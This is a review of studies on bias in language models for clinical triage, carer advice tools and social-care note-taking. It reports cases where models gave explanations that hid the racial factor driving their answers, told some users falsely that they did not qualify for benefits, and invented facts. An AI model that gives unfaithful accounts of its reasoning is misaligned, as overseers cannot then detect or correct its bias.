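Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, found a less favourable result with harder cases. They started with 1,734 real clinical cases from the medical journal JAMA, each with four possible answers. They removed those about pregnancy or women's health and those that stated the patient's ethnicity, then wrote male, female and neutral versions of the rest and added Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or White identities. They tried prompts on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and fine-tuned a ninth, GPT-4o mini, on examples balanced by gender and ethnicity.

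Fine-tuning narrowed the accuracy gap between male and female patients from 1.6 percentage points to 1.0. A measure of imbalance in the gender differences, where 0 means balanced, moved from −0.25 to −0.02. However, the model was more accurate for both sexes than for the neutral version before fine-tuning, and less accurate for both afterwards.

For ethnicity, the same measure went from −0.49 to 0.60, so the imbalance reversed direction and grew slightly. Accuracy for Black patients went from 2.5 points above the accuracy for cases that stated no ethnicity to 2.4 points below it, while accuracy for Arab patients went from 1.0 point below to 5.5 points above. The gap between the best and worst groups grew from about 6 points to 8.

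These shifts may be partly due to chance, and the table gives no uncertainty ranges. Most of the ethnic differences are close to multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per group, so a 2.5-point difference would be about five questions. The shifts are still a good reason to check every group after fine-tuning, since the result would have looked like a success in a test of gender alone.

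Prompts were no more dependable. An instruction to be fair almost eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's ethnic imbalance (from −0.68 to 0.06), but lowered its accuracy by nearly 4 points for both men and women. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the fairness instruction roughly doubled Llama 3's gender imbalance.

### Bias in the explanation

A model can give two patients the same correct answer but explain it differently, so Benkirane and colleagues also scored the explanations. They used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. By comparing 100 pairs of sentences that differed only in gender, they found the direction in which the numbers move when a text becomes more "feminine". They then measured how far each explanation's numbers lay in that direction.

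Explanations sometimes changed when accuracy did not. With a fairness instruction, GPT-3.5's accuracy for Arab patients did not change, but its explanations moved 0.51 points in the feminine direction. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o mini to write explanations, and its feminine lean for female patients fell from 3.02 to 0.13, close to neutral. The lean almost disappeared in dermatology, but in cardiology an existing masculine lean grew from −1.24 to −1.94.

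It is hard to know what these scores mean for a patient. Wording that leans feminine isn't necessarily wrong or harmful, and the researchers acknowledge as a limitation that no clinician read the explanations. Rickman's comparison of Gemma's summaries is more useful here because it shows which facts and phrases differed.

### Why two studies disagree about prompting

Two other studies compared fine-tuning with prompting and reached opposite conclusions. *Enhancing Fairness in Large Language Models for Clinical Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), a protocol in the journal JoVE, reports that fine-tuning reduced bias more than prompts did. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts generally worked better than training. Both studies tested the same version of Mistral 7B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

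Despite its title, the JoVE protocol has no clinical task. It gave Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Dolly 7B sentences with a missing word and three choices, one stereotyped, one opposed to the stereotype and one neutral. The bias score is the share of valid answers that were stereotyped:

$$\text{bias score} = \frac{N_s}{N_s + N_{as} + N_n}$$

where $N_s$, $N_{as}$ and $N_n$ count the three kinds of answer. A model that always picked the opposite stereotype would get a perfect score of 0, though always assuming that nurses are men is also a bias. The researchers fine-tuned the models on part of a set of 25,020 questions with unbiased answers, covering the same four subjects as the test (gender, race, religion and occupation).

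The researchers then gave the fine-tuned models the same twelve prompts they had given the original models, six of which included an instruction to avoid prejudice. This tests whether fine-tuning adds anything to prompting, but doesn't show which works better alone.

Xu and colleagues compared them separately on six open models of 7 or 8 billion weights, and also tried the prompts on GPT-4o mini. In BBQ, one of their two tests, the model reads about a situation and is asked a question that the description doesn't give enough information to answer. For example, an office has a person who jogs after work and a person who uses a wheelchair, and the model is asked which is productive. The score is the percentage of answers that avoid the stereotype, either by choosing the other person or by declining to choose.

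| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 81.2 | 50.3 |
| Prompt: warn about bias | 52.6 | 91.6 | 61.3 |
| Prompt: recheck the answer | 82.7 | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| Prompt: rewrite the question first | 95.5 | 92.1 | 78.4 |
| Prompt: think step by step to avoid bias | 82.8 | 92.6 | 92.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.1 | 81.2 | 40.3 |
| Preference optimisation | 58.6 | 85.9 | 45.9 |
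| Subtracting a "bias vector" from the weights | 82.8 | 90.0 | 47.3 |
| Training for helpfulness and safety | 46.1 | 47.3 | Not tested |

The "bias vector" in the table is the change in weights from training a copy of the model to give biased answers. Subtracting it worked well on two of these three models and was the best of the eight remedies on a fourth, DeepSeek's older chat model, but subtracting it also damaged the models' other abilities. For instance, Llama 3.1's accuracy on a test of everyday cause and effect fell by 34 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation caused hardly any loss of other abilities.

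The scores for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 with no remedy are close to 50, which is what choosing between the two people at random, without prejudice, would produce. A model can score much higher only by consistently choosing against the stereotype or by declining to choose, so the test partly measures how often a model responds that the question has no answer. A prompt that draws attention to bias can encourage that response.

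Xu and colleagues trained the model on StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped sentences and their opposites. The model learned to follow a sentence about a physicist going to work with "She is a young woman with perfect vision." This teaches the model to assert the opposite stereotype, but gives it no practice in saying that it can't tell. The JoVE protocol used an altered version of StereoSet for its test, so the test was close to Xu and colleagues' training material. This helps to explain why fine-tuning did so much better in the JoVE protocol.

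The gap was smaller in Xu and colleagues' second test, which used five-turn conversations, still shorter than a care record. Llama 3.1 averaged 86.4 with the four prompts, 83.5 with the four kinds of training and 76.8 with neither. Rewriting the question was much less effective in these longer exchanges, partly because it sometimes changed the question's meaning.

Xu and colleagues also found that prompts worked better in larger versions of Qwen2.5, while the benefit of training stayed about the same. Preference optimisation on gender examples alone reduced other kinds of bias nearly as well as training on examples of every kind. That is encouraging for a service with few examples, but GPT-4o mini's results on the JAMA cases show that improvement doesn't always carry over from gender to ethnicity.

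Neither study shows which remedy a care service should choose. In care, a model often can't decline to answer, because someone has to decide whether Mrs Hall gets a visit and her file contains enough information to decide. The triage experiments are closer to that situation. Step-by-step prompting made ratings less consistent in four of the five models in EQUITRIAGE, while fine-tuning on real ratings made Qwen2.5-7B more consistent.

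### Finding race inside a model

The remaining approach changes the model's internal activity while it is running, without changing its weights. At each layer, that activity is a list of a few thousand numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to convert the list into a longer one, whose entries are called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally corresponds to one recognisable idea, such as heart surgery.

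An autoencoder learns this translation by lowering a loss, which *SteerRM* (2026) gives in this form:

$$L = \lVert h - \mathrm{Dec}(f)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

Here $h$ is the original list of numbers, $f$ is the list of features, and $\mathrm{Dec}(f)$ is the reconstruction of $h$ from those features. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large or numerous active features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. After finding a feature, researchers can turn it up or down to see whether the model's answer changes, which is called steering.

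In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) ran hospital discharge summaries through the 2- and 9-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma 2 and looked for the features inside each model that best predicted whether the patient was Black or White. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, so the prediction had to rely mostly on other clues.

In both models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American". It also responded to health conditions more common among Black patients, and to cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

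Ahsan and Wallace tested whether this feature affected decisions by turning it up while the models read 500 accounts of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. Ordinary mentions of race probably have a much smaller effect, because the researchers turned the features up to a level chosen to produce many "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent.

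The models also had to state the patient's race and explain their answer. After steering, they usually labelled the patient as Black, but no explanation gave race as a reason. In one example, the smaller model cited stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication instead. A social worker checking the model's reasoning for prejudice would have found nothing wrong. This is a more serious problem for oversight than the differences in wording that Benkirane and colleagues measured, because here the researchers knew what had changed the answer and the explanation left it out.

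### Switching the feature off

Ahsan and Wallace then tried to reduce bias by setting the feature to zero. They first asked the models to invent 500 patients with each condition and counted how many were Black.

| Condition | Model | No remedy | Prompt against stereotypes | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
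| Fibroids (growths in the womb) | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off one feature produced a lower share of Black patients than the prompt did every time. The comparison treats a lower share as better, without setting a target based on how common each condition really is. The original shares are so high that a reduction is very likely an improvement, but the table doesn't show how far they should fall.

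The next tests were closer to real work. The researchers gave the models accounts of real hospital stays and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. They also asked whether patients in Q-Pain, the set of cases used in the pain audit, should get pain relief. Each case had one version with a Black patient and one with a White patient, and the researchers compared how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" between the two, on a logarithmic scale.

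Race made a statistically significant difference in all five combinations of task and model. The largest gap was 0.51, for fibroids, which means the odds of "yes" were about 1.7 times as high for the Black version. The other gaps were between 0.15 and 0.20 in size, which means the odds differed by a factor of about 1.2. In the pain cases, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger model favoured White patients.

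This time the researchers switched off every feature they could link to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The preference for "yes" or "no" changed by only 0.01% to 2.9%. The gap between Black and White versions stayed the same in three of the five tests and fell slightly in the other two, by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy. Switching off features in five layers at once didn't help either.

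A sentence telling the model not to make assumptions based on race did better and significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests. In the fifth, on cocaine, it overcorrected and made the model favour "yes" for White patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest one possible reason for the difference. A model inventing a patient has to choose a race, so a feature for race has a direct effect. When the model judges a long hospital note, information about race may be spread over many features and mixed with medical information. They point out that, because of this mixing, switching off a feature that represents both race and pregnancy complications could remove information the model needs.

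Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives a more general reason for caution. Steering a feature could push a model's answers in different directions depending on the text, and could disturb unrelated features. Duan tested 300 features in each of four small models, but not on questions of bias or care. Duan could partly predict which features would have these side effects, but the predictions were weakest for Gemma 2 2B, one of the two models that Ahsan and Wallace used.

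### Steering without an autoencoder

Researchers can also steer a model without identifying separate features. They run two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as race, and calculate the average difference in internal activity. They then add or subtract that difference while the model works on a new case:

$$\tilde{h} = h + d\,\alpha\,\mu$$

Here $h$ is the normal activity at one layer, $\mu$ is the average difference, $\alpha$ is the strength and $d$ is the direction (+1 or −1). *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) applies this method to credit decisions to test whether racial information inside a model could change its decisions even when approvals look equal.

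Steering can work well when the bias concerns the form of language. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used it to reduce six models' preference for Standard American English. Steering beat prompting and LoRA fine-tuning on every measure of bias in all six models. But one of those measures, based on the probabilities the models gave to each dialect, fell by only 7% to 21%. Dialect shows in the wording of a sentence, which may make it easier to isolate than the influence of race on a medical judgement.

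Steering has been less successful on clinical records. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether real discharge summaries showed that a patient had each of 16 conditions, such as diabetes or high blood pressure. Changing the sex stated in the prompt changed the answer in 25.1% of cases. Some of those changes may be due to conflicting information, since the summary stayed the same and its pronouns would often have contradicted the prompt.

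Two existing steering methods barely improved the model's accuracy. Out of roughly 12,000 answers, one method corrected 3 more than it made wrong, and the other corrected 19 more. Three prompts all lowered its accuracy, and asking the model to reason step by step made 6,206 more answers wrong than it corrected, out of about 17,000.

Sakib and colleagues' own method examines each case before deciding whether to intervene. It translates the activity at each layer into a score for "yes" and a score for "no", and subtracts one from the other to get a margin, $m$. Comparing an early layer with the last one gives three possibilities. If the layers favour different answers, the method leaves the case alone. If they agree, it calculates a correction:

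$$e = \begin{cases} m_{\text{early}} & \text{if } |m_{\text{last}}| - |m_{\text{early}}| > \tau \\ -\max(m_{\text{early}}, 0) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line strengthens the early preference when it has grown by more than a threshold $\tau$. The second weakens an early "yes" that has hardly grown, and leaves an early "no" unchanged. The method then adds $2\alpha e$ to the margin of the final answer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. It can be applied without knowing the patient's sex or which detail is misleading the model.

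The method corrected 17.7% of the model's wrong answers (roughly 400) but made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong (roughly 200). The share of answers that changed with the patient's sex fell from 25.1% to 21.5%. It fell most for the conditions where it had been highest, from 53.5% to 38.0% for high blood pressure and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes, but rose by more than three percentage points for two other conditions.

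Those corrections seem to be connected with sex, because the method fixed 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the stated sex changed, but 4.9% of the errors that occurred for both sexes. It also corrected more answers than it made wrong in Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, though the researchers did not test larger models or attributes such as race or age.

Even after correction, more than a third of the answers about high blood pressure changed when the stated sex was changed. The method also needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it could adjust a decision on whether Mrs Hall should have a visit but couldn't correct a summary that left out her falls.

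## What is known from tools made for carers and care workers?

Researchers have built several tools to advise family carers, and the tools' answers usually score better than those of the standard model they are built on. The studies of three dementia tools, published between 2024 and 2026, did not compare the answers given to different groups of carers, so they provide no evidence about fairness. In social care, councils report that AI note-taking saves a lot of time. Carers in England trust the notes far more when a social worker checks them, but their trust doesn't show whether checking removes bias.

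### A model that looks things up

The Caregiving Language Model (CaLM) was an early attempt to make a small model reliable enough for families to use. Parmanto (2024), in *A Reliable and Accessible Caregiving Language Model (CaLM)*, combined fine-tuning with retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The collection held 8,568 documents, mostly about dementia care and delirium, cut into 196,926 short passages. The software turned each passage into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, did the same with the carer's question, and compared the two:

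$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the list for the question and $d$ the list for a passage. The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for how large the numbers are. A score near 1 means the question and the passage are close in meaning. The three closest passages went into the prompt.

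When a tool uses retrieval, its advice depends heavily on the collection it searches. About 95% of the passages in CaLM's collection came from journal articles and a library on delirium, and only 5% from carers' forums and support websites. A question about a problem that families often discuss but researchers seldom study would match few passages.

Parmanto fine-tuned two models with 7 billion weights each, LLaMA 2 and Falcon, on 415 question-and-answer pairs and tested them on another 66. (The paper mentions 581 pairs in all but doesn't account for the other 100.) Fine-tuned LLaMA 2 with retrieval gave references in all 66 answers, and they were correct in 80%. GPT-3.5, with retrieval but no fine-tuning, gave correct references in 62% of the 66. It gave references in only 46 answers, but about nine in ten of those were correct. LLaMA 2 scored higher because it always gave references, though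 they were less reliable than GPT-3.5's.

Software scored the answers by how closely they resembled reference answers, which an annotator had checked. No carers judged the answers. GPT-4 helped to write the test questions from the same documents that CaLM searches, which probably inflated the result. All three models are long out of date, so CaLM is mainly of historical interest.

Parmanto did not compare the quality of answers by carers' language, ethnicity, sex, income or literacy. An improvement in the average answer does not show that a tool has become fairer. Suppose a new tool raises the share of useful answers from 60% to 80% for carers who are fluent in English, and from 50% to 55% for the one in five carers who aren't. The average rises from 58% to 75%, but the gap between the groups grows from 10 to 25 percentage points.

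### A better-informed ChatGPT

In *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) improved ChatGPT-4o by changing only its prompts. Outreach workers listed questions that carers often ask, and a nurse practitioner answered them from recognised guidelines. The researchers turned the resulting 90 question-and-answer pairs into prompts covering topics such as coping, social support and cultural values.

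They then asked the ordinary and enhanced versions 32 new questions. Twelve people rated the answers from 1 to 7 on nine statements, without knowing which version had produced each answer. Each person saw only some of the questions, which gave 192 ratings per statement for each version. Ratings differed significantly on three statements, which covered actionable advice, relevance and the rater's satisfaction. The largest gain was 0.40 points, for actionable advice. Ratings for accuracy, clarity, trust and safety did not differ significantly.

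The satisfaction result is best set aside because the reported average was lower for the enhanced version (4.58) than for ordinary ChatGPT (5.44), although Zhou and colleagues count the result as an improvement and the raters' interview comments support them. The other two gains are less certain than they look because the statistical test treated the 192 ratings as independent when they came from only twelve people.

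Some questions concerned carers whom services often fail, such as one asking for Spanish-language support in Virginia and another asking for activities in Korean. The enhanced version scored higher for relevance on the six questions about cultural values, but all six raters for those questions were nurses, doctors or social workers. The study lists only two raters as family carers, and both rated answers to general questions about dementia. One of them describes herself in her interview as a nurse practitioner.

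The raters also scored whether each answer was "balanced and free from bias", and the scores showed no significant difference. These scores can't detect unequal treatment, because a rater who reads the answer to one carer doesn't know what another would have been told. Zhou and colleagues asked each question once per version and never varied who was asking, so the study doesn't compare groups of carers.

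### Training a model to be kind

*Empathy by Design* (Umucu, Solis and colleagues, 2025) used preference optimisation to fine-tune three small open models on 1,000 questions about Alzheimer's disease and caring, and tested them on 500 more. A language model wrote a better and a worse answer to each training question. It was instructed to write better answers that were short, simple and friendly and prescribed nothing, and worse answers that were rude, used complex terms and prescribed medication.

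| Model | Correctness (0–1) | Empathy (0–1) | US school grade needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.730 → 0.782 | 0.696 → 0.725 | 12.7 → 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.522 → 0.720 | 0.522 → 0.720 | 10.4 → 9.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.706 → 0.755 | 0.707 → 0.756 | 11.9 → 9.3 |

All three models improved on every measure in the table, but other models judged correctness and empathy, and the figures have problems. DeepSeek's scores for correctness and empathy are identical to three decimal places, both before and after training, and Mistral's differ by 0.001. Such a close match is unlikely for two separate qualities, so one column may be a copying error. The paper's text also gives a rise in Llama's empathy score from 0.71 to 0.83, which is much larger than the gain in the table.

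The reading grades are the results most relevant to fairness. After training, Llama's answers still required about twelve years of schooling, and those from a version that used retrieval to look up facts required 13.6. Retrieval could therefore help well-educated carers while making the answers less useful to those who struggle to read.

Umucu and colleagues hope to reach underserved Hispanic, Native American and veteran communities. They warn that the tool may work less well for people from diverse backgrounds, because the training answers contain a narrow range of ways to be polite, but they did not measure this. Contrasting friendly answers with rude ones also would not teach a model to treat carers alike. Poulain and colleagues' method came closer to teaching equal treatment, because the teacher model was not given information about who the patient was.

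### Having a second model check for stigma

One carer study, *RubRIX* (Goel, Lee and colleagues, 2026), set out to reduce bias. It collected more than 20,000 posts from online forums for carers and had six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, answer them. A seventh, GPT-5-nano, checked each answer against 29 yes-or-no questions about possible harms, such as ignoring distress, sounding too certain or using stigmatising language. The model that wrote the answer then rewrote it using the feedback.

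In one case, a woman with dementia kept trying to "go home" although she was already there. The first answer from MedAlpaca, a medical model, was that she "is not in her right mind" and belonged in a nursing home. The rewritten answer suggested acknowledging her feelings and gently moving on to a comforting activity.

After one rewrite, flags for bias and stigma fell by 83% to 100% on the dementia forum, depending on the model, and by 77% to 100% on a general forum for carers. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because GPT-5-nano judged the rewrites with the same questions it had used to suggest the changes. The original answers also had few faults by this measure, triggering on average between one and three of the 29 questions on the dementia forum.

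The researchers agreed with GPT-5-nano's judgement in 133 of 150 cases, so it was applying the questions roughly as they intended. Clinicians who read 50 pairs of answers saw "modest yet consistent improvements" in empathy. They also found new errors, including a reference to a "sunshine list", which would earn a patient more privileges but may not exist.

The method is promising for insulting or dismissive wording, which is visible in a single answer. It would miss a case where two carers get equally polite answers but only one answer mentions respite care. Goel and colleagues did not vary who the carer was, so the fall in flags is not evidence about differences between groups.

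Giving a model access to carers' own writing may change its answers less than one would hope. *One Question, Four Voices* (Ni, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 85 questions from a dementia forum. The answers came from other carers, doctors, ChatGPT and CareGPT, a version of GPT-4 that retrieves earlier forum discussions. CareGPT was barely distinguishable from ChatGPT on 28 measures of style, support and content. Both wrote long, formal, well-organised advice on a narrow range of topics, while the carers also discussed money, legal matters and daily care. Adding posts from an under-represented group to a tool's collection might likewise change its answers little.

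### When the answer depends on who asks

Tests on general models suggest that the missing comparisons matter. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Llama 3 and Qwen3 were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified for government benefits, although the rules did not depend on gender. A carer who believes they do not qualify may never apply. On medical questions, Llama 3 advised Black users to seek medical attention more often than it advised White users to, which could help them or worry them unnecessarily.

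Answers can also differ between groups in how hard they are to use. Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, had models answer medical questions for patients of different sexes, ages and ethnicities. The advice for Indigenous and intersex patients was more complex and less readable. A test that checked only whether the advice was correct would not have detected this difference.

Models may answer differently when the user is a carer. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a set of tests for carer tools, cites research in which models gave people who presented themselves as patients or carers 17% more supportive language than they gave practitioners, but 19% less specific knowledge. Some simplification is sensible, but Mrs Hall's daughter may need to know exactly which signs of infection to look for.

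*InvisibleBench* also covers advice that assumes a particular kind of family or income. "Hire respite care" is no use to someone who can't afford it, and "set boundaries" may be poor advice where several generations share a home and expect to look after one another. Making the answers to counterfactual pairs match would not help here, because these carers need different advice.

### Tools for particular cultures and languages

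The most direct test of cultural adaptation involved Chinese American carers. In *Evaluating the Cultural Relevance of AI Therapist Responses for Chinese American Caregivers*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) worked with community partners to write messages that these carers might send to a support chatbot. GPT-4o answered 40 prompts with and without added cultural context. Thirty-six Chinese American carers rated the answers with added context significantly higher for cultural competence, empathy and relevance.

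The study by Liang and colleagues is better evidence than most because the tool's intended users rated its answers. These carers judged that context improved the answers. The study did not compare them with any other carers, so it can't show whether a gap between groups existed or shrank. The carers also rated how well the answers suited them, not whether the advice was sound.

Here the community partners supplied the details, which left the model less to guess than in Mardian and Liu's experiment, where the equity sentence led models to invent patients' ethnicity. A tool that inferred a carer's culture from her name would reintroduce guesswork.

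Other teams have designed tools for one community from the start. Bosco, Otenen and colleagues (2025) studied how easily people could use an AI dementia tool made for Black American carers (*Designing a Multimodal and Culturally Relevant Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementia … Tool*). In Hong Kong, Cheng and Ng (2025) built a GPT-4o chatbot for dementia carers and studied whether they found it acceptable (*The PDC30 Chatbot*). A tool can only help carers if they can use it and find it acceptable, but that doesn't show its advice is as good as the advice other carers receive.

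Researchers could ask a tool the same questions in several languages and have bilingual raters compare the answers. In *Assessing the role of Large Language Models in Mild Cognitive Impairment Management*, Xiao, Pan and Jiang (2025) put 72 questions to ChatGPT-4, Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi to compare answers in English and Chinese, with five health professionals and five care partners as raters. A similar test of a carer tool would also need to vary the carer's income and reading level, and to check whether the services it recommends exist locally and offer help in the carer's language.

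The choice of raters also matters. *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen*, a 2026 audit of the support that models offer dementia carers, drew its raters from a general online panel and its questions from English-language forums. The paper acknowledges both limits and notes that recruiting many dementia carers would burden people already under strain.

### AI notes in social care

Care workers mostly use language models to take notes. Magic Notes, a British product, records a conversation, transcribes it and drafts a summary in the council's own format. More than 40 local authorities have piloted it, according to Meers and colleagues, and Sandwell Council estimated that it cut administrative time by 63%. The children's charity Coram (2025) reports a pilot in which staff finished case notes and assessments 50% to 60% faster. The time needed to write up a supervision meeting fell from 40 minutes to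 under 10, and transcripts were more than 96% accurate, compared with a target of 85%.

An average accuracy of 96% can hide a serious problem for some people. If transcripts were 97% accurate for nine people in ten and 87% accurate for the tenth, the average would still be 96%. In an hour's conversation of 9,000 words, the transcript would have 270 wrong words for each of the nine and 1,170 for the tenth.

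English Language Toolkit's *Automatic transcripts* describes a study of police interviews in which transcription software made more errors, and more serious ones, for speakers with non-standard accents. Meers and colleagues cite healthcare studies that found similar problems with some dialects and speech disorders. Many people who need social care have had a stroke or have another condition that affects speech. If the software mistranscribes a mention of a fall, a summary of the transcript can't recover it, so a council should measure accuracy separately for people with these conditions.

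The choice of model for the summary also matters, since Rickman found gender differences in Gemma's summaries but none in Llama 3's. *Magic Notes*, Newcastle City Council's official record of its tool, lists Deepgram for transcription, with OpenAI's Whisper as a backup, and an OpenAI language model for the summaries. Rickman tested no OpenAI model, so the results don't show whether Newcastle's summaries differ by gender.

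Coram reports that social workers often rewrote the drafts in their own style and added details. These additions could restore information that a draft had left out, but they could also introduce the social worker's own bias or go mainly to clients whose cases seemed most serious in the draft. A council could check for this by keeping the drafts and comparing the number of additions for women and men, though this would reveal only the omissions that staff had noticed.

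Staff seem to like the tools even when they doubt their accuracy. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that practitioners saved time and felt more engaged with the people they were visiting. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, was more worried. It interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 English and Scottish authorities during 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute as calling current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

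### Can a human reviewer catch the bias?

Carers in England consider it essential that social workers check AI notes. Meers and colleagues had 1,102 carers read about a needs assessment for someone called Alex. In one version the social worker typed the notes, in another AI wrote them and the social worker checked them, and in a third AI wrote them and nobody checked them. The table shows average ratings for four of the nine questions, where 3 is neutral and higher is better.

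| The process... | Social worker's notes | AI notes, checked | AI notes, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Was impartial | 3.94 | 3.79 | 3.21 |
| Treated Alex as a person | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |

Reviewed AI notes did about as well on impartiality and information as the social worker's own. Reviewing them did not remove the concerns about privacy or about treating Alex as a person.

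The experiment measured what people think of review when it works, because the scenario told them that the social worker had made corrections "where necessary". In practice, according to the Probation Institute's summary of the Ada Lovelace Institute's study, social workers accepted full responsibility for the tools but varied widely in how they saw the tools' reliability and the role of human review.

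Review should work best when the reviewer was at the meeting. A social worker who heard Mrs Hall describe two falls may well notice that the summary mentions only one. Someone who uses a model to summarise ten years of old records has no such memory and would have to read the file, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Even for a new assessment, replaying an hour-long recording would take 40% of the two and a half hours that Swindon's pilot saved per assessment.

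Bias is harder to catch than error because the reviewer sees only one version of the summary. Several carers in the survey wanted the person assessed to receive the summary and correct it. That would help with missing facts, since Mrs Hall knows best how often she has fallen, but she has no second version to compare it with either.

A council could give reviewers that comparison by having the model also summarise a copy of each record with the sex swapped. Comparing summaries for a single case would cause false alarms, because two summaries of the same record also differ by chance. The comparison is more useful as a regular audit of several hundred records, with individual review kept for spotting errors and omissions in cases the reviewers know, which people do well.

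### What the law requires

The British government's 2026 guidance on AI in social care is non-statutory, so in England the binding duties come mainly from the Equality Act 2010. The Act prohibits indirect discrimination, where a practice that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Section 149 also requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In Bridges (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and that the supplier's commercial secrecy did not excuse the failure. By the same reasoning, a council that buys a note-taking tool should not simply accept the supplier's word that the tool is fair.

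In the United States, section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under that section required providers, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use attributes such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule applies to tools that providers use in clinical decisions, so it does not protect a family carer who asks ChatGPT for advice at home.

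Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, systems are high-risk if public authorities use them to judge eligibility for essential services or if they triage emergency patients. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment, unless they profile people, and a supplier might argue that a summarising tool is preparatory. Gemma's summaries of Mr and Mrs Smith are a good reason to test summarising tools anyway, since the summary may be most of what the decision-maker reads. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so buyers need to check which dates now apply.

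## What does reducing bias cost in accuracy, fluency and relevant detail?

Some but not all remedies have made models less accurate. Researchers have seldom measured whether remedies make a model's writing less fluent, and fluency is a poor guide to whether a summary includes what a person needs. The best-documented drawback concerns relevant detail. When researchers told models to avoid bias, the models usually became worse at recognising when a difference between groups matters.

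### Why fairness measures can conflict

Suppose Mrs Hall's council uses a model to pick out people who need care. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the need whom the model picks anyway. The predictive value (PPV) is the share of its picks who do need care, and the detection rate is the share of people in need whom it finds. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how these rates depend on one another and on $p$, the share of the group that needs care:

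$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{detection rate}$$

In a hypothetical example, 20% of group A and 40% of group B need care, with a predictive value and detection rate of 0.8 in each group.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Need care | 200 | 400 |
| Need care, and the model picks them | 160 | 320 |
| Don't need care | 800 | 600 |
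| Don't need care, but the model picks them | 40 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 13.3% |

The model's picks are equally likely to be right in both groups, and it finds the same share of the people who need care in each. But people who don't need care are more than twice as likely to be picked if they are in group B. When the share of people who need care differs between groups, such a model can avoid this gap only if its picks are always right.

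Chouldechova used the equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In the data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of White defendants. If a high score was equally likely to be correct for both groups, at least one error rate had to differ between them.

Forcing the rates to match can do harm. To bring group B's false positive rate down to 5% without changing the predictive value, the model could pick only 120 people in need and 30 who are not. It would then miss 280 people in need instead of 80.

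A council could also set a different threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated risk score and two groups, in which 50% and 30% of people have the outcome. With a threshold of 0.5 for both groups, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the model misses 28.2% of true cases in the first group and 52.6% in the second. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.3 almost equalises both error rates. But those figures imply that only about 54% of the people flagged in the second group would then have the outcome, compared with 73% in the first.

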